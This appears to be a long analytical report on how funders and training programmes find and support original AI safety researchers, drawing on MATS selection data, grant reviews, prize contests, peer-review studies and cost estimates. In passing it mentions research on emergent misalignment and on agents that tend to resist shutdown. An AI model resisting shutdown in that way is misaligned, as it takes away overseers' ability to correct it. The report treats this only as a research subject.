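The details on shard theory come from AXRP (2023), an interview podcast. Those on singular learning theory come from Timaeus, the organisation that applies it to alignment, and those on belief-state geometry come from Shai's first post about the work, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024).

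| Direction | Opened by | Training at the time | Guidance | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimisation, 2019 | Evan Hubinger and four colleagues | Hubinger was an undergraduate | Scott Garrabrant of MIRI was a co-author | MIRI, for at least part of the work |
| Infra-Bayesianism, 2020 | Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel | Kosoy had a mathematics degree and had worked in the software industry | No mentor known | MIRI |
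| Natural abstractions, 2020–21 | John Wentworth | Undergraduate degree and work at technology companies | No mentor known | LTFF grants |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 | Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu | Christiano had a doctorate in computer science and had led OpenAI's alignment team | Christiano was the senior researcher | The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded |
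| Shard theory, 2022 | Quintin Pope and Alex Turner | Pope was a doctoral student working on biological data | Pope's supervisor worked with him on an unrelated topic | Unclear |
| Singular learning theory for alignment, 2023 | Daniel Murfet, with Timaeus | Established mathematician | No mentor in alignment known | University of Melbourne, then a $142,000 grant to Timaeus |
| Belief-state geometry, 2024 | Shai and colleagues | Neuroscience and physics | Researchers with complementary skills | A Lightspeed Grant, then PIBBSS |
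| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues | A mixed team under Evans, who had a doctorate in philosophy | Evans | Truthful AI, which Evans founded |

These researchers had different kinds of education. A funder who required a doctorate would have turned away Hubinger, Kosoy and Wentworth, and one who only considered people already in the field would have missed Murfet. The work on learned optimisation and emergent misalignment came closest to the usual apprenticeship, with junior researchers working beside an experienced one on the same problem. Evans's team found emergent misalignment by accident, while studying whether models can describe behaviours they learned in training. A mentor can teach someone to take such odd results seriously, but cannot make them occur.

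Money clearly helped. Non-profits or philanthropic grants paid for at least part of the work in seven of the eight cases, and the sums were often small, like the $142,000 Timaeus started with. Most of that money paid people to pursue an idea they already had, and almost none was meant to make them original.

But a list of successes cannot show how often such spending works. Most people who received LTFF grants opened no new direction. Many other people also had a mathematics degree, no mentor and plenty of ideas. Comparing Wentworth's background with theirs would be more informative than comparing it with Kosoy's. The table can rule out some supposed requirements, but it does not show how to produce original researchers.

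Training programmes are more common in the backgrounds of people who helped a research direction grow. Jesse Hoogland, a physics graduate who became Timaeus's executive director, had attended MATS under Hubinger, according to Timaeus. Gietelink Oldenziel joined Timaeus's core team to work on strategy and outreach, and co-wrote the belief-state paper. Another co-author, Paul Riechers, was a MATS scholar during part of that work. Martín Soto, who helped discover emergent misalignment, had worked on decision theory as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023.

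Murfet's case illustrates why such people matter. Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory long before anyone applied it to alignment, and Murfet knew the mathematics. The theory became a direction in AI safety once other people built an organisation around it, hired assistants and tested its predictions. Murfet and his colleagues reported that in 2024 they confirmed several of those predictions and extended their main techniques to models with billions of parameters. Courses and fellowships can supply people for this work even if they never teach anyone to come up with the initial idea.

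In December 2022, a few weeks after Shimi published his score, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, Refine's host, released an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate the features that neural networks mix together. Within a year, several groups, including one at Anthropic, had applied the method to language models, and it became one of the most popular in interpretability. Anthropic's researchers were pursuing similar ideas at the time, so Conjecture deserves only part of the credit. Still, Conjecture did more for a new research direction by paying three researchers to work on a problem they understood well than by asking Refine's five participants to be radically different.

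### Mentors in other sciences

Older sciences have had enough mentors and students for researchers to compare. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied American Nobel laureates in *Scientific Elite* (1977) and interviewed 41 of them. Of the 92 who had done their prizewinning research in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under older laureates as students, postdocs or junior collaborators. Many of them said these mentors had taught them standards, such as what counts as an important problem or a good solution, more than particular facts. This fits the idea that research taste passes from person to person.

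But Zuckerman also found that future laureates tried hard to work with the best scientists, who chose their students carefully. If only the ablest students got into those laboratories, about half of the laureates might have had laureate mentors even if the mentors taught them nothing. She started with people who had won the prize, so her figures do not show how many equally able students of the same mentors never won it.

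In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger found a way to reduce the role of selection. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors. Göttingen lost many of its leading mathematicians, including Emmy Noether and Richard Courant, while some departments lost nobody. Students who had chosen Göttingen for its professors suddenly had to finish their doctorates without them. Waldinger compared how mathematics students fared before and after the dismissals, both in departments that lost professors and in departments that did not.

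The professors mattered a great deal. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its members. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average department and a clearly good one, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by about 13 percentage points and the chance of later becoming a full professor by about 10. The students had not chosen to lose their teachers, so this is much better evidence than Zuckerman's that teaching matters. But good departments may also help students through reputation and contacts, and becoming a full professor does not show that a mathematician took the field in a new direction.

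His *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) used the same dismissals to study the professors who stayed. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians who lost excellent colleagues in their department published about as much as before. If AI safety research works similarly, putting a strong researcher in a shared office may help the students there a lot and the established researchers only a little. That would be a reason to pay senior people to teach, and it would weaken the idea that original work comes mainly from gathering brilliant people in one place.

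*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), by Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi, examined whether students went on to work independently of their mentors, which neither of Waldinger's studies did. It used academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists, who had published more than a million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. The study compared the protégés of mentors who would later win a major prize with those of mentors who had similar records but never won. All of the protégés had trained before the prize, so it could not have helped the mentors attract better students.

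Protégés of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as their matched counterparts to win a prize themselves, join the National Academy of Sciences or become one of the most cited people in their field. They were also more likely to pioneer their own research topics. The most successful usually worked on original topics rather than their mentor's, and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

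The matching reduces selection bias but does not remove it. A mentor who is good at spotting important problems may also be good at spotting promising students, including those whose strengths don't show in their publication records. The most independent students may also leave their mentor's topic because they are already original, in which case pushing other students to leave would not make them original. Even an effect of this size would not have made Refine likely to succeed. If mentoring of this quality quadrupled a success rate of 2%, a programme with five participants would still have no successes about two times in three.

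The study suggests that Shimi was wrong to treat mentoring mainly as a threat to originality. Students can learn from a mentor how to judge a problem, then use that judgement elsewhere. In the older sciences they had years to do both. A fellow who spends ten weeks on her mentor's project has barely finished it when the programme ends, and an employer who hires her for that experience will probably want her to do similar work.

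## Can funders tell in advance who will be original?

If people already have much of their originality before they are funded, a funder has to spot it before there is any original work to judge. The most detailed data on how well anyone in AI safety does this come from an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, dated 10 May 2026. It compares what successful applicants submitted with how mentors later rated them.

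The analysis sits on a website separate from MATS's own, and a language model seems to have written at least part of it. Its figures for the summer 2026 cohort, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, match MATS's *Summer 2026* page, so it probably draws on real records. But it contains slips, such as the overview's claim that application features explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, when the figure for one cohort is 34%. This evidence alone isn't enough reason for a funder to change how it works, though some of the patterns also appear in much larger studies of other funders.

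### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. Language models screened and scored the applications, mentors reviewed about 600 of the applicants, and about 120 people received offers.

The score for empirical research gave research skills a weight of 50%, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The formula multiplied the research-skills part by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they hoped to join. If both got the same marks on all three parts, an applicant from a distant field would score a fifth lower than an insider. That may be sensible for a ten-week project, but a formula like this might have lowered Adam Shai's score, because he came to belief-state geometry from neuroscience.

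Applicants to three earlier cohorts took a standard coding test called CodeSignal. One part of the analysis, *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, measured how well the test predicted who got in. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. This figure, called the AUC ("area under the curve"), would be 50% for a coin toss and 100% for a perfect test.

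Among fellows in the programme, coding scores did not predict mentors' ratings. The correlations in the three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match.

Combining the test with other information helped somewhat. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* added applicants' education and technical background and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and research independence. Together these features explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. But only 57, 67 and 55 fellows had complete data, and a model with many predictors will fit a small group partly by luck. The later cohorts had roughly nine predictors, and nine random numbers per person would on average appear to explain 14% of the variation among 67 people and 17% among 55.

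### Why a useful test can look useless

Selection can also have the opposite effect and hide a good predictor. Suppose that across all applicants a test score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and so explains a quarter of the variation in it. A programme then admits only the 5% with the highest scores. Their scores differ little, so who does best among them depends mostly on other qualities.

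The size of the effect depends on how much the scores of the people admitted still vary. If *ρ* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among everyone, the correlation among those admitted is

*r* = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²).

For the top 5% of a bell curve, *u* (the group's standard deviation divided by the whole population's) is about 0.37, so the correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. The test then explains only 4% of the variation within that group, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

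MATS also weighed other qualities, which can make the correlation negative. Applicants with poor coding scores usually got in because something else about them was impressive, and that may have made them good fellows. This could explain the small negative correlations in two cohorts even if coding ability helps.

The unsigned analysis nevertheless recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Its data cannot support dropping the test completely, because they don't show how people with very low scores would have done. MATS could safely ignore small differences between high scorers. MATS would have to admit some people who score below a possible minimum to learn whether it needs one.

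The overall application score shows a similar decline. Its AUC for predicting whether any mentor would put the applicant on a list of people to take was 82% among all applicants and 68% among those who reached the mentors. The 82% figure is partly circular, since a low score could stop an applicant from reaching the mentors.

### A test of taste

For summer 2026, many mentors gave applicants a test that asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, which comes closer to what a funder of original research wants to know. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, another part of the MATS analysis, covers the 393 people who took this test. When an applicant ranked by a mentor was compared with one ranked by no mentor, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time. Mentors ranked 47% of the people in the top-scoring group and 12% of those in the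 lowest-scoring group.

The taste scores had almost no correlation with the overall application scores, so the test may measure something a CV misses. But combining the two predicted the mentors' choices only slightly better than the application score alone, and the improvement could have been due to chance. If mentors saw the test results before they chose, some of the agreement between the taste scores and their choices would reflect mentors following the test.

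Applicants can also use AI tools to cheat. The graders suspected 24 people of doing so, and those people averaged 64.2, close to the top group's 64.4. Mentors mostly did not choose them, but a funder that sets such a test as homework will increasingly need a way to tell whether it is measuring the applicant's taste or the AI's.

Even an honest high score shows only that someone can assess a direction that somebody else has proposed.

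### What mentors reward

None of these results measures originality. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The four ratings were correlated, and a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation. A fellow who carried out the mentor's project well would score higher than one who spent the summer doubting that it was worth doing, though the doubter might be more original.

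Being chosen by a mentor is an even worse measure of originality, because it shows whom mentors wanted to work with. A test that predicted their choices perfectly would only reduce the time they spend reading applications.

Research plans should be a better guide to originality, because each fellow has to explain what to work on and why. But *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that graders' scores for these plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts) and hardly at all with whether fellows later published. The graders may have been looking for something worthwhile that mentors and journals don't reward, such as how much the work would reduce risk, or they may have been guessing. The data don't show which, and the most recent fellows had had little time to publish.

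An applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor in the analysis, associated with both better ratings and more publications afterwards. It helps funders find productive people, but is less useful for judging someone like Wentworth, who came to alignment from industry.

A programme can also choose people after watching them work. MATS offers some fellows at least six more months, based on their mentor's evaluation and a review of their proposed research. But it accepts about 80% of those who apply for the extension, so it turns away few people at this stage, even though it knows far more about them than when it first admitted them. A funder looking for originality might do better to admit people more freely at the start and be much more selective about whom it supports for several years.

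### Small grants, two years later

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had to choose grantees without watching them work. In the larger of two early rounds, it divided $875,150 among 21 grantees through a mixture of independent votes and discussion (*April 2019*, 2019). In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked for public evidence of what the grants in both rounds had produced and compared the results with what one might have expected.

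| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The table leaves out five grants, worth $195,000, that Sempere did not assess because of a conflict of interest. Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate is 48% if all the grants with little information available failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere put it at 30% to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, but he thought it might be about right for a fund that was supposed to take risks.

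Sempere deliberately kept the review quick. He searched Google and two forums and mostly did not contact the grantees. When he followed up on some who seemed to have produced nothing, he found that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. The people who assess the LTFF's choices therefore miss less visible work, as the fund itself does.

Sempere's categories are also a poor measure of originality. One of the grants that did better than expected paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and the average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. A grant that did as well as expected kept a community centre in Moscow open. Neither grant was meant to start a new research direction, though both may have been excellent uses of money.

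Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed were noticeably more successful. Sempere thought this suggested a system in which people first prove themselves through unpaid work and then get paid, but added that it has drawbacks. One is that it favors people who can afford to work unpaid.

He kept his assessments of nearly all the grantees private, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and the review might be wrong. Some of the LTFF's managers saw the private version and found it useful. Other funders could learn only from the totals, so they could not check whether the fund's managers had been right about particular people, or which of their reasons had been good.

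### Paying for finished work

Prizes avoid much of this guesswork because judges assess finished work instead of predicting who will produce it. They can check a proof or experiment, ask other people to find mistakes and see whether anyone wants to build on it. They still have to recognise good work, and sceptics such as Yudkowsky doubt that the field can do that.

In early 2022, Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. From 197 proposals, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The proposals were easier to judge than most work in the field because ARC could look for counterexamples, as in the builder-breaker exercise.

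*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explained that ARC ran the contest mainly to find researchers it might hire. As a hiring test, the contest took little time. Holden Karnofsky, who was ineligible for a prize because he sat on ARC's board, submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000. He had never written machine-learning code or read a textbook on the subject, and he estimated that the proposals took him 20 to 30 hours.

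The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Sam Marks, who won $20,000 and later did interpretability research at Anthropic. Another winner, Jacob Hilton, received $10,000 for one proposal and a share of $5,000 for another. He had already worked at OpenAI, and went on to join ARC and lead it. The contest evidently attracted capable people, and it could reveal who had new answers to ARC's question. But because ARC set the question, the contest didn't test whether entrants would have asked a new one themselves.

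The AI Alignment Awards of 2023 also set the questions. One contest was about AI systems that keep their skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. The other was about designing an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to cause a shutdown. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to support the second contest. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, there were 118 entries and seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus honourable mentions of $1,000.

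The judges sometimes rewarded ability more than results. Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that the proposal that won Thane Ruthenis an $11,000 prize wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis himself recognised. But Wentworth was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood one part of the problem. A grantmaker reading an application also judges the applicant's ability, but Wentworth could base his judgement on finished work.

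The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for theorems about why useful agents tend to resist or seek shutdown, and for a proposed way around them. He has since developed the proposal with colleagues and tested it in small experiments. A group led by Ethan Perez won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of how other models behave. That paper has probably influenced more research than any other winning entry, but Anthropic had published it before the contest closed, so the prize cannot have caused it. Jan Betley received one of the $1,000 mentions. Two years later he was lead author of the paper that reported emergent misalignment.

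An older contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and let entrants choose their own subject. The two winners of the third round were Vanessa Kosoy, for the research agenda that led to infra-Bayesianism, and Alex Turner, who later helped start shard theory. Kosoy was already known in the field. Turner was a doctoral student working on the computational design of molecules, and he thought about alignment for five to ten hours a week in spare moments.

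Judges in these contests thus recognized three people who later opened new research directions. That is encouraging, but the three contests made about 85 awards, and it is easy to pick out the successes afterwards. A fair test would compare the winners with the entrants who won nothing, whose later work is much harder to trace. The judges of the AI Alignment Awards also placed seven other entries above Betley's, so they would not have chosen him if they had been picking one person to fund for five years.

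### Paying the rent until the prize

A researcher receives a prize only after paying for the work. Someone who needs $60,000 a year and spends two years on a problem has to find $120,000 before any judge sees the result. A larger prize makes the risk more attractive, but it doesn't cover her rent while she works. Unless an investor or another funder advances the money, the contest will mostly attract people who have savings, have a salary, or work on problems they can solve quickly.

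The AI Alignment Prize seems to have had this difficulty. After 16 awards, one observer said that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that let them concentrate on it. Turner replied that he had developed his entry in his spare time. The observer had a job and had not entered, because a worthwhile entry would have taken about a month. Someone who considered entering ARC's contest had a similar worry, because they had other commitments and could work on it only occasionally, and ARC had warned that it might close the contest early.

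Contests can discourage beginners. The four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. Turner guessed that newcomers gave up when they saw how polished the winning work was, and said he had felt this himself in the second round. One organiser concluded from the discussion that beginners needed gradual rewards rather than one large prize, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. But a newcomer who unexpectedly won money from ARC after about a month on LessWrong said winning made them want to try harder.

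A funder could combine the two methods by giving many people grants for a few months, then using what they produce to decide whom to support for years. Small prizes would let in people the first grants missed. ARC used its contest to find staff in a similar way, but here the reward would be time for researchers to work on their own questions.

### How much peer reviewers can see

For decades, science funders have asked experts to rank proposals, and some have kept the scores. In the largest study, from 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research, made between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, previous grants, degrees and institution.

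Proposals that reviewers scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, were followed by 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The difference was greatest among the most-cited 0.1% of papers, where they produced about 22% fewer. Reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show. Nintil's *Grant peer review*, a survey of the research, presents this study as the main evidence in favour of peer review.

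In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant with above-average citations had a better score than one with below-average citations only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

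The two results are compatible. Part of the gap comes from range restriction, the same effect that weakened MATS's coding test, because Fang and colleagues compared only proposals that reviewers already thought were good. Citations also vary enormously between grants, so a real average difference of 15% is hard to detect when comparing two individual proposals, though it still matters to an agency spending billions of dollars. Reviewers could also recognise a few exceptional proposals, since grants with scores in the best 2% received significantly more citations than the rest.

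Neither study measured originality, and a paper can get thousands of citations by providing a convenient method. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to novelty. They randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 experts, and measured each proposal's novelty by how much it combined subjects that earlier papers had not combined. Reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

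The experiment did not establish that the reviewers were wrong, because unusual proposals may actually fail more often. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, followed papers published in 2001 and treated a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had. Highly novel papers had more variable results. They were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely to be in the long run.

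A funder that wants a few great successes should therefore often back proposals that careful reviewers mark down. It should also wait longer before judging its choices, because a programme that checks citations after two years may conclude that funding its most original people was a mistake. Biomedical reviewers share an idea of what a good experiment looks like, but AI safety reviewers disagree about what the problem is, so they have more ways to misjudge a new approach.

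### Drawing lots

If experts cannot reliably rank good proposals, a funder might stop asking for rankings. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. A partial lottery would save reviewers time, and a novel proposal in the draw would have the same chance as a conventional one. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

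The better a funder's tests are, the more it loses by choosing people by lottery instead. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants would become original researchers, and a funder can support 100 people. The table shows how many of the ten it would pick on average, assuming that the test scores of the ten and of the other 990 follow bell curves with the same spread.

| How often the test puts an original researcher above another applicant | Original researchers funded | Original researchers missed |
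|---|---|---|
| 50% (a pure lottery) | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 54% | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 63% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 82% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The percentages come from the NIH scores, MATS's taste test and its application score. These predicted outcomes other than originality, so they could be more or less accurate at predicting originality. Even so, the table may help explain why optimists and pessimists about selection both have a point. A test that is right 63% of the time doubles the number of original researchers a funder supports, which is valuable if the test takes little money and time, but it also rejects most of the original researchers who apply. A test that is right 54% of the time may not be worth the hours senior researchers spend on it, which they could spend supervising someone.

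A lottery can't help a proposal that reviewers reject before the draw. If they mark down novelty at that stage, the funder will be drawing at random from conventional ideas. One remedy is to let any single reviewer enter a proposal in the draw, so that it needs one enthusiast instead of a good average score. Disagreements within the field would then be useful, since a theorist could save a proposal that every experimenter on the panel disliked.

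Lotteries could also worsen the problem of insincere applicants. Habryka fears that people already learn to imitate what selectors want, and a lottery would require less imitation because applicants would only have to look acceptable. Mentors may also put less effort into fellows assigned by chance. Lotteries are therefore better suited to independent grants and borderline cases than to choosing every fellow in a programme like MATS. Funders should still directly fund the few applicants whom reviewers consider exceptional, since the NIH scores suggest that reviewers can sometimes recognise them.

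A lottery would also let funders fairly compare people who got support with similar people who did not. MATS could fill the last 60 places in a cohort by drawing from 120 borderline applicants, which would create two groups of 60 that differed only by chance. Detecting a doubling in the rate of originality, from 2% to 4%, would require 1,100 people per group, or about 18 such cohorts. Differences in jobs and publications might show up much sooner. The summer 2026 round had about 63 people on its waiting list, roughly enough to begin.

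## What fellowships and grants have produced, and at what cost

Most programmes that train AI safety researchers judge their results by asking former participants where they work, what they have published and how much the programme helped. The answers describe what happened to carefully selected people. A funder also needs to know what those people would have done without the programme, and little of the evidence addresses that.

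### Where MATS fellows end up

When it invited applications for summer 2026, MATS reported that its 446 fellows had co-written more than 150 papers. About 80% of alumni worked directly on AI safety or security. Around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field, including Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. By autumn the totals had grown to more than 500 fellows and 200 papers.

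The two percentages have stayed the same since 2025, when MATS used them to recruit an earlier cohort. They cover only alumni who finished before 2025, as MATS restated in its autumn announcement. Leaving out newer alumni is reasonable because they may need time to find work, but it means the 80% describes smaller cohorts that entered a less crowded job market.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and got 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment and 68% had published research. A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 replies, perhaps a quarter of everyone who had taken part in MATS. The results appear in the unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, with a warning that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer.

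That analysis concludes that alumni mostly valued MATS for professional connections and a stronger résumé. Its own table puts research and technical skill first, with 32 mentions, followed by résumé (30), connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). But the gap between the first two is negligible, and the three benefits that help people get hired total 75 mentions. The table's employment figures are harder to accept. They imply that about 95% of the 106 respondents worked for an AI safety organisation and about 81% for a leading AI company, but the accompanying text gives the first figure as 50% to 80% or more.

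Skills gained in a fellowship make someone a better researcher wherever they work, but a better résumé or a reference may only affect which of several capable people gets a job. If a safety team has one opening and hires a MATS fellow over someone about as good, the field gains almost nothing, even though the fellow's career has changed a great deal.

In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, mentors assessed 56 of the 63 fellows. They judged that within a year 77% could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation.

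Later outcomes partly test those forecasts. In December 2024, about nine months after the forecasts, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows who had stayed for a four-month extension. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, three had no job, and one had co-founded an organisation. Most people in the extension had wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The mentors may still have been right about the fellows' ability, since getting a job also depends on how many jobs there are. Because the forecasts describe what a fellow could do, a funder who uses them to predict results will expect too much.

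### Courses that come before a fellowship

ARENA, the engineering bootcamp in London, surveyed everyone who finished its two courses in 2026, so it avoids the problem of missing replies.

| Course | Applicants | Participants | Safety job arranged by the end | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | none reported | 28 |
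| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 | 19 |

In 2024 ARENA presented the four jobs as a sign that it was achieving its aims. One reader asked how four people could have got through a hiring process in about a month, and what would have happened without the course. In the 2026 results, six participants in the summer course had safety jobs arranged, but ARENA disclosed that all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others were being considered for jobs they had heard about through the course, and ARENA reported one such case from the winter course. The 55 participants in the two courses therefore traced three possible jobs to ARENA, though more may have followed later.

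Participants in ARENA's summer course rated their skill in interpretability at 3.7 out of ten beforehand and 6.4 afterwards. They also estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. If they are right, ARENA saved about a month for those who would have studied the material anyway.

Many participants might not have finished the curriculum on their own. TARA is a part-time course that teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where They Are* reports that TARA participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or lower. An ARENA participant similarly said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. People who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate how well they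 would have managed without it, but the structure a course provides could easily matter more than how much it speeds up learning.

A critic of ARENA's teaching methods pointed out that anyone the course accepts already has high potential for safety research, and thought most participants could have done a solid short research project without it.

Another reader compared the 2024 results with a public grant of £245,895 for that course, or about £7,450 per participant. ARENA pays for travel and housing but keeps the cost down by giving no stipend. The grant comes to about £61,000 for each of the four people who had jobs at the end. If those four also had their offers before they arrived, that figure doesn't measure what the course achieved.

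### What AI Safety Camp pays for a new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. In January 2024 its organisers published an estimate they had commissioned of what it costs the camp to add one researcher to the field. The estimate comes from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which surveyed past participants. Only 24 of them replied, about 10%, so Arb also traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps, whether or not they had answered the survey.

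Of those 101 people, 21 had published nothing before the camp and later published work on AI or AI safety other than their camp project. Thirteen of them already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Arb settled on a conversion rate of 5% to 10%.

Searching public records for everyone is much better than relying on those who reply. But with only eight cases in 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% because of chance alone. Arb's test also counted papers on AI in general, so someone who went on to make AI systems more capable could pass it. A student with no publications may well publish something within a few years without attending any camp.

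To estimate the cost per new researcher, Arb assumed that about 100 people would attend each year and that the camp would spend between $60,000 and $300,000. Depending on the budget and conversion rate, the cost ranges from $6,000 to $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 is narrower because it pairs the low budget with the low conversion rate and the high budget with the high rate. AI Safety Camp quoted the narrower range when it told donors that it might have to close.

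Other readings of Arb's data widen the range a great deal. Four survey respondents called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment. If nobody else among the 249 past participants was converted, the rate is 1.6% and each new researcher costs between $37,500 and $187,500. If all 21 people with new publications count, each costs between $2,900 and $14,400. The highest of these figures is 65 times the lowest, and nobody has disputed a single fact about the participants. (One of the people who called the camp pivotal was Arb's own co-founder, as Arb disclosed.)

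Sam Holton, who co-wrote the assessment, expected the camp to have redirected hardly anyone and was surprised by how many people it had. He guessed that spending money on creating new researchers was worth slightly more than giving it to established ones. The Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 a year for an existing researcher and about $53,000 for a year of training grants.

Those comparisons leave out the cost of supporting researchers afterwards. Suppose the camp produces a researcher for $30,000, and philanthropists then support her for ten years at $80,000 a year. The total is $830,000, and the camp accounts for less than 4% of it. If an AI company or a government hires her instead, philanthropists pay nothing for her later work, as Arb Research observed. A cheap program is therefore a much better bargain for a donor who expects someone else to employ the researchers it produces.

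### Counting research instead of researchers

A simple count of new researchers gives the same weight to someone who leads a laboratory for 30 years and someone who publishes once and leaves. To account for such differences, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that trains researchers, used quality-adjusted research years to measure results in its cost-effectiveness models of training programmes. This unit weights each year of research by the researcher's ability and seniority, and by how useful the Center considers the subject. Compared with a year of an ordinary scientist's work, a professor's year counts ten times as much and an engineer's or doctoral student's counts a tenth as much. One reader asked what these weights were based on.

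Holton converted his estimate for AI Safety Camp into the same unit. He assumed a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work, with later years given less weight. This comes to 333 quality-adjusted years per $1m, which he thought was similar to the Center's estimate for ML Safety Scholars, its summer course for students.

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of ten years. If the new researcher spends the decade as an engineer, those ten years count as one under the Center's weights, and the camp produces 33 quality-adjusted years per $1m. If she spends it as a professor, which is unlikely, the camp produces 3,333. Including her salary for ten years, at $80,000 a year, cuts Holton's original figure from 333 to 12. The common unit makes programmes easier to compare only if people agree on the weights, and a theorist like Wentworth would reject the Center's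 view of which subjects are useful.

### Who replies and who gets the credit

All these surveys probably overstate success, because people who have done well are more willing to reply. The next table shows how much the missing replies could matter. It gives the share of respondents who worked on AI safety, then the share of all participants who did, assuming first that none of the nonrespondents worked on it and then that all of them did.

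| Survey | Replies | Respondents in AI safety | If no one else was | If everyone else was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS extension, December 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| AI Safety Camp, published 2024 | 24 of about 249 | 71%, including side projects | 7% | 97% |

The truth is probably between these extremes, and Arb's two methods give some idea of where. In its survey, 17% of respondents called the camp pivotal, while its career histories suggested a rate of 8%. If other surveys overstate the effect by a similar factor, their headline results are about double the true figures.

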